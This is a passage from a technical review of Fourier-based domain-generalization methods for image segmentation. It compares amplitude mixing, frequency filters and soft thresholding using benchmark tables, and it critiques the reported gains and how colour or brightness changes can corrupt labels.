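| Method | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rein | 66.12 | 60.51 | 65.90 | 64.18 |
| With RaffeSDG | 61.78 | 58.98 | 62.72 | 61.16 |
| With FACT (amplitude mix) | 64.75 | 60.27 | 64.66 | 63.23 |
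| With Saito and Hotta's filter, separate for each channel | 67.39 | 60.08 | 66.66 | 64.69 |
| With their filter on amplitude only | 66.84 | 61.56 | 66.50 | 64.97 |
| With their complete filter | 67.75 | 61.38 | 67.59 | 65.57 |

The complete filter improved on Rein by 1.39 points on average, while amplitude mix reduced the score by 0.95. A lack of variety could explain why mixing did not help, but not why it lowered the score. Saito and Hotta suggest that the altered colours misled the network. Other results weaken their argument about variety. Xu and colleagues found donors from the same domain about as useful as any others on PACS, although their networks also trained on two other domains. In *FOUND*, mixing clear-day photographs improved detection in rain.

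RaffeSDG did worst, and altered colours can explain only part of that, because the separate-channel version of the new filter also changes the colours but still beat Rein. A more important difference may be that RaffeSDG removes the average colour completely.

In the amplitude-only row, the amplitude step adds 0.79 points. The complete version also multiplies the phase angles by the mask. As in semantic-aware mixup, this treats angles as plain numbers, so halving the nearly equal phases 179° and −179° gives nearly opposite ones, 89.5° and −89.5°. This shifts the picture's broad shading somewhat arbitrarily. Masking the phase raised the average by another 0.6 points, but Saito and Hotta don't report the spread between training runs, so the difference could be chance.

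The filter's effect also depends on the training data, as their tests in bad conditions show:

| Training | Night | Snow | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, Rein | 55.56 | 72.13 | 81.09 | 75.19 |
| Cityscapes, with filter | 58.82 | 71.07 | 81.17 | 69.19 |
| GTA5, Rein | 49.40 | 64.74 | 72.19 | 61.63 |
| GTA5, with filter | 50.37 | 66.69 | 72.44 | 64.57 |

The filter probably helps at night because it darkens the training images while keeping their edges. Saito and Hotta attribute the 6-point loss in rain to raindrops, which disturb the high frequencies that the filter makes the network rely on. But the network trained on GTA5 gained almost 3 points on the same rainy images. Each weather condition has only about 100 test images.

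Better training seems to matter more than the filter. Englert and Dubbelman's network, which also uses DINOv2, scored 71.8 when trained on GTA5 and tested on Cityscapes without adaptation, 4 points above the filter's result.

### Removing small amplitudes

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization with Fourier Transform and Soft Thresholding*, keep the donor but clean up its spectrum. They noticed faint shadows of the donor's background in retinal photographs after amplitude mixing. To remove them, they subtract a threshold $T$ from every donor amplitude and set any negative result to zero:

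$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{new}}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{A}(x)+\lambda\,\max\big(\mathcal{A}(x')-T,\,0\big).$$

In each colour channel, $T$ is 5% of the largest donor amplitude.

This threshold is higher than it seems because, when pixel values start at 0 for black, the largest amplitude is always the zero-frequency term. In a 224×224 photograph with a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.2 and amplitudes inversely proportional to frequency, the zero-frequency term is 25,088, so the threshold is 1,254. A wave that repeats once across the frame has an amplitude of about 1,750, and one that repeats twice has about 875, so only the donor's average colour and broadest shading remain. Unless the software first centres the pixel values around zero, which would lower the threshold, the method does little more than fade the image towards the donor's average colour, and so the shadows disappear.

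The two methods compared differ only in the threshold, which raised the average Dice score slightly, from 82.80 to 82.88 for the optic cup and from 92.29 to 92.34 for the disc. Across the eight combinations of held-out dataset and structure, it raised the score in four and lowered it in four. Pan and colleagues call the improvement significant, but these numbers do not support that. *Frequency-Based Federated Domain Generalization for Polyp Segmentation* (2024) applies the idea to federated learning, using both this threshold and a hard one that does not reduce the larger amplitudes.

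### When amplitude carries the label

Changing an image's amplitudes can make its label wrong. Suppose an even patch of grass has red, green and blue values of 60, 120 and 40. Multiplying all three by 0.5 gives 30, 60 and 20, a darker green. Multiplying them by 2/3, 1/3 and 1 gives 40, 40 and 40, a grey like pavement. A filter with separate settings for each channel can do something close to this to any large, even region, and the network then learns to label grey ground as grass.

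Saito and Hotta avoid this by using one factor for all channels, which keeps the proportions between the colours. In their comparison, separate filters lowered the score by 0.9 points. The drop fits their argument, but the score is an average over 19 classes, so it does not show that grass and pavement were responsible.

Using one factor does not help when brightness determines the label. The rows [0, 4, 0, 0] and [0, 5, 0, 0] have identical phases. If a value of 4 means healthy tissue and 5 means disease, the diagnosis depends only on amplitude, and a swap can turn one row into the other without updating its label. A computed tomography (CT) scan comes close to this case because its pixel values measure how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. Liu and colleagues rescale their images to the same mean and spread before training, which already discards overall brightness.

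A small bright lesion is less vulnerable to amplitude changes than an evenly brighter organ, because its outline also affects the phase and the network can compare it with the surrounding tissue. *PhaseAT* avoids the problem by keeping the amplitudes and shifting the phases, but this may move the outline. FedDG's gains come from outlining organs, where the label depends on the position of an edge, so they are weak evidence that amplitude changes would be safe when the diagnosis depends on tissue brightness.
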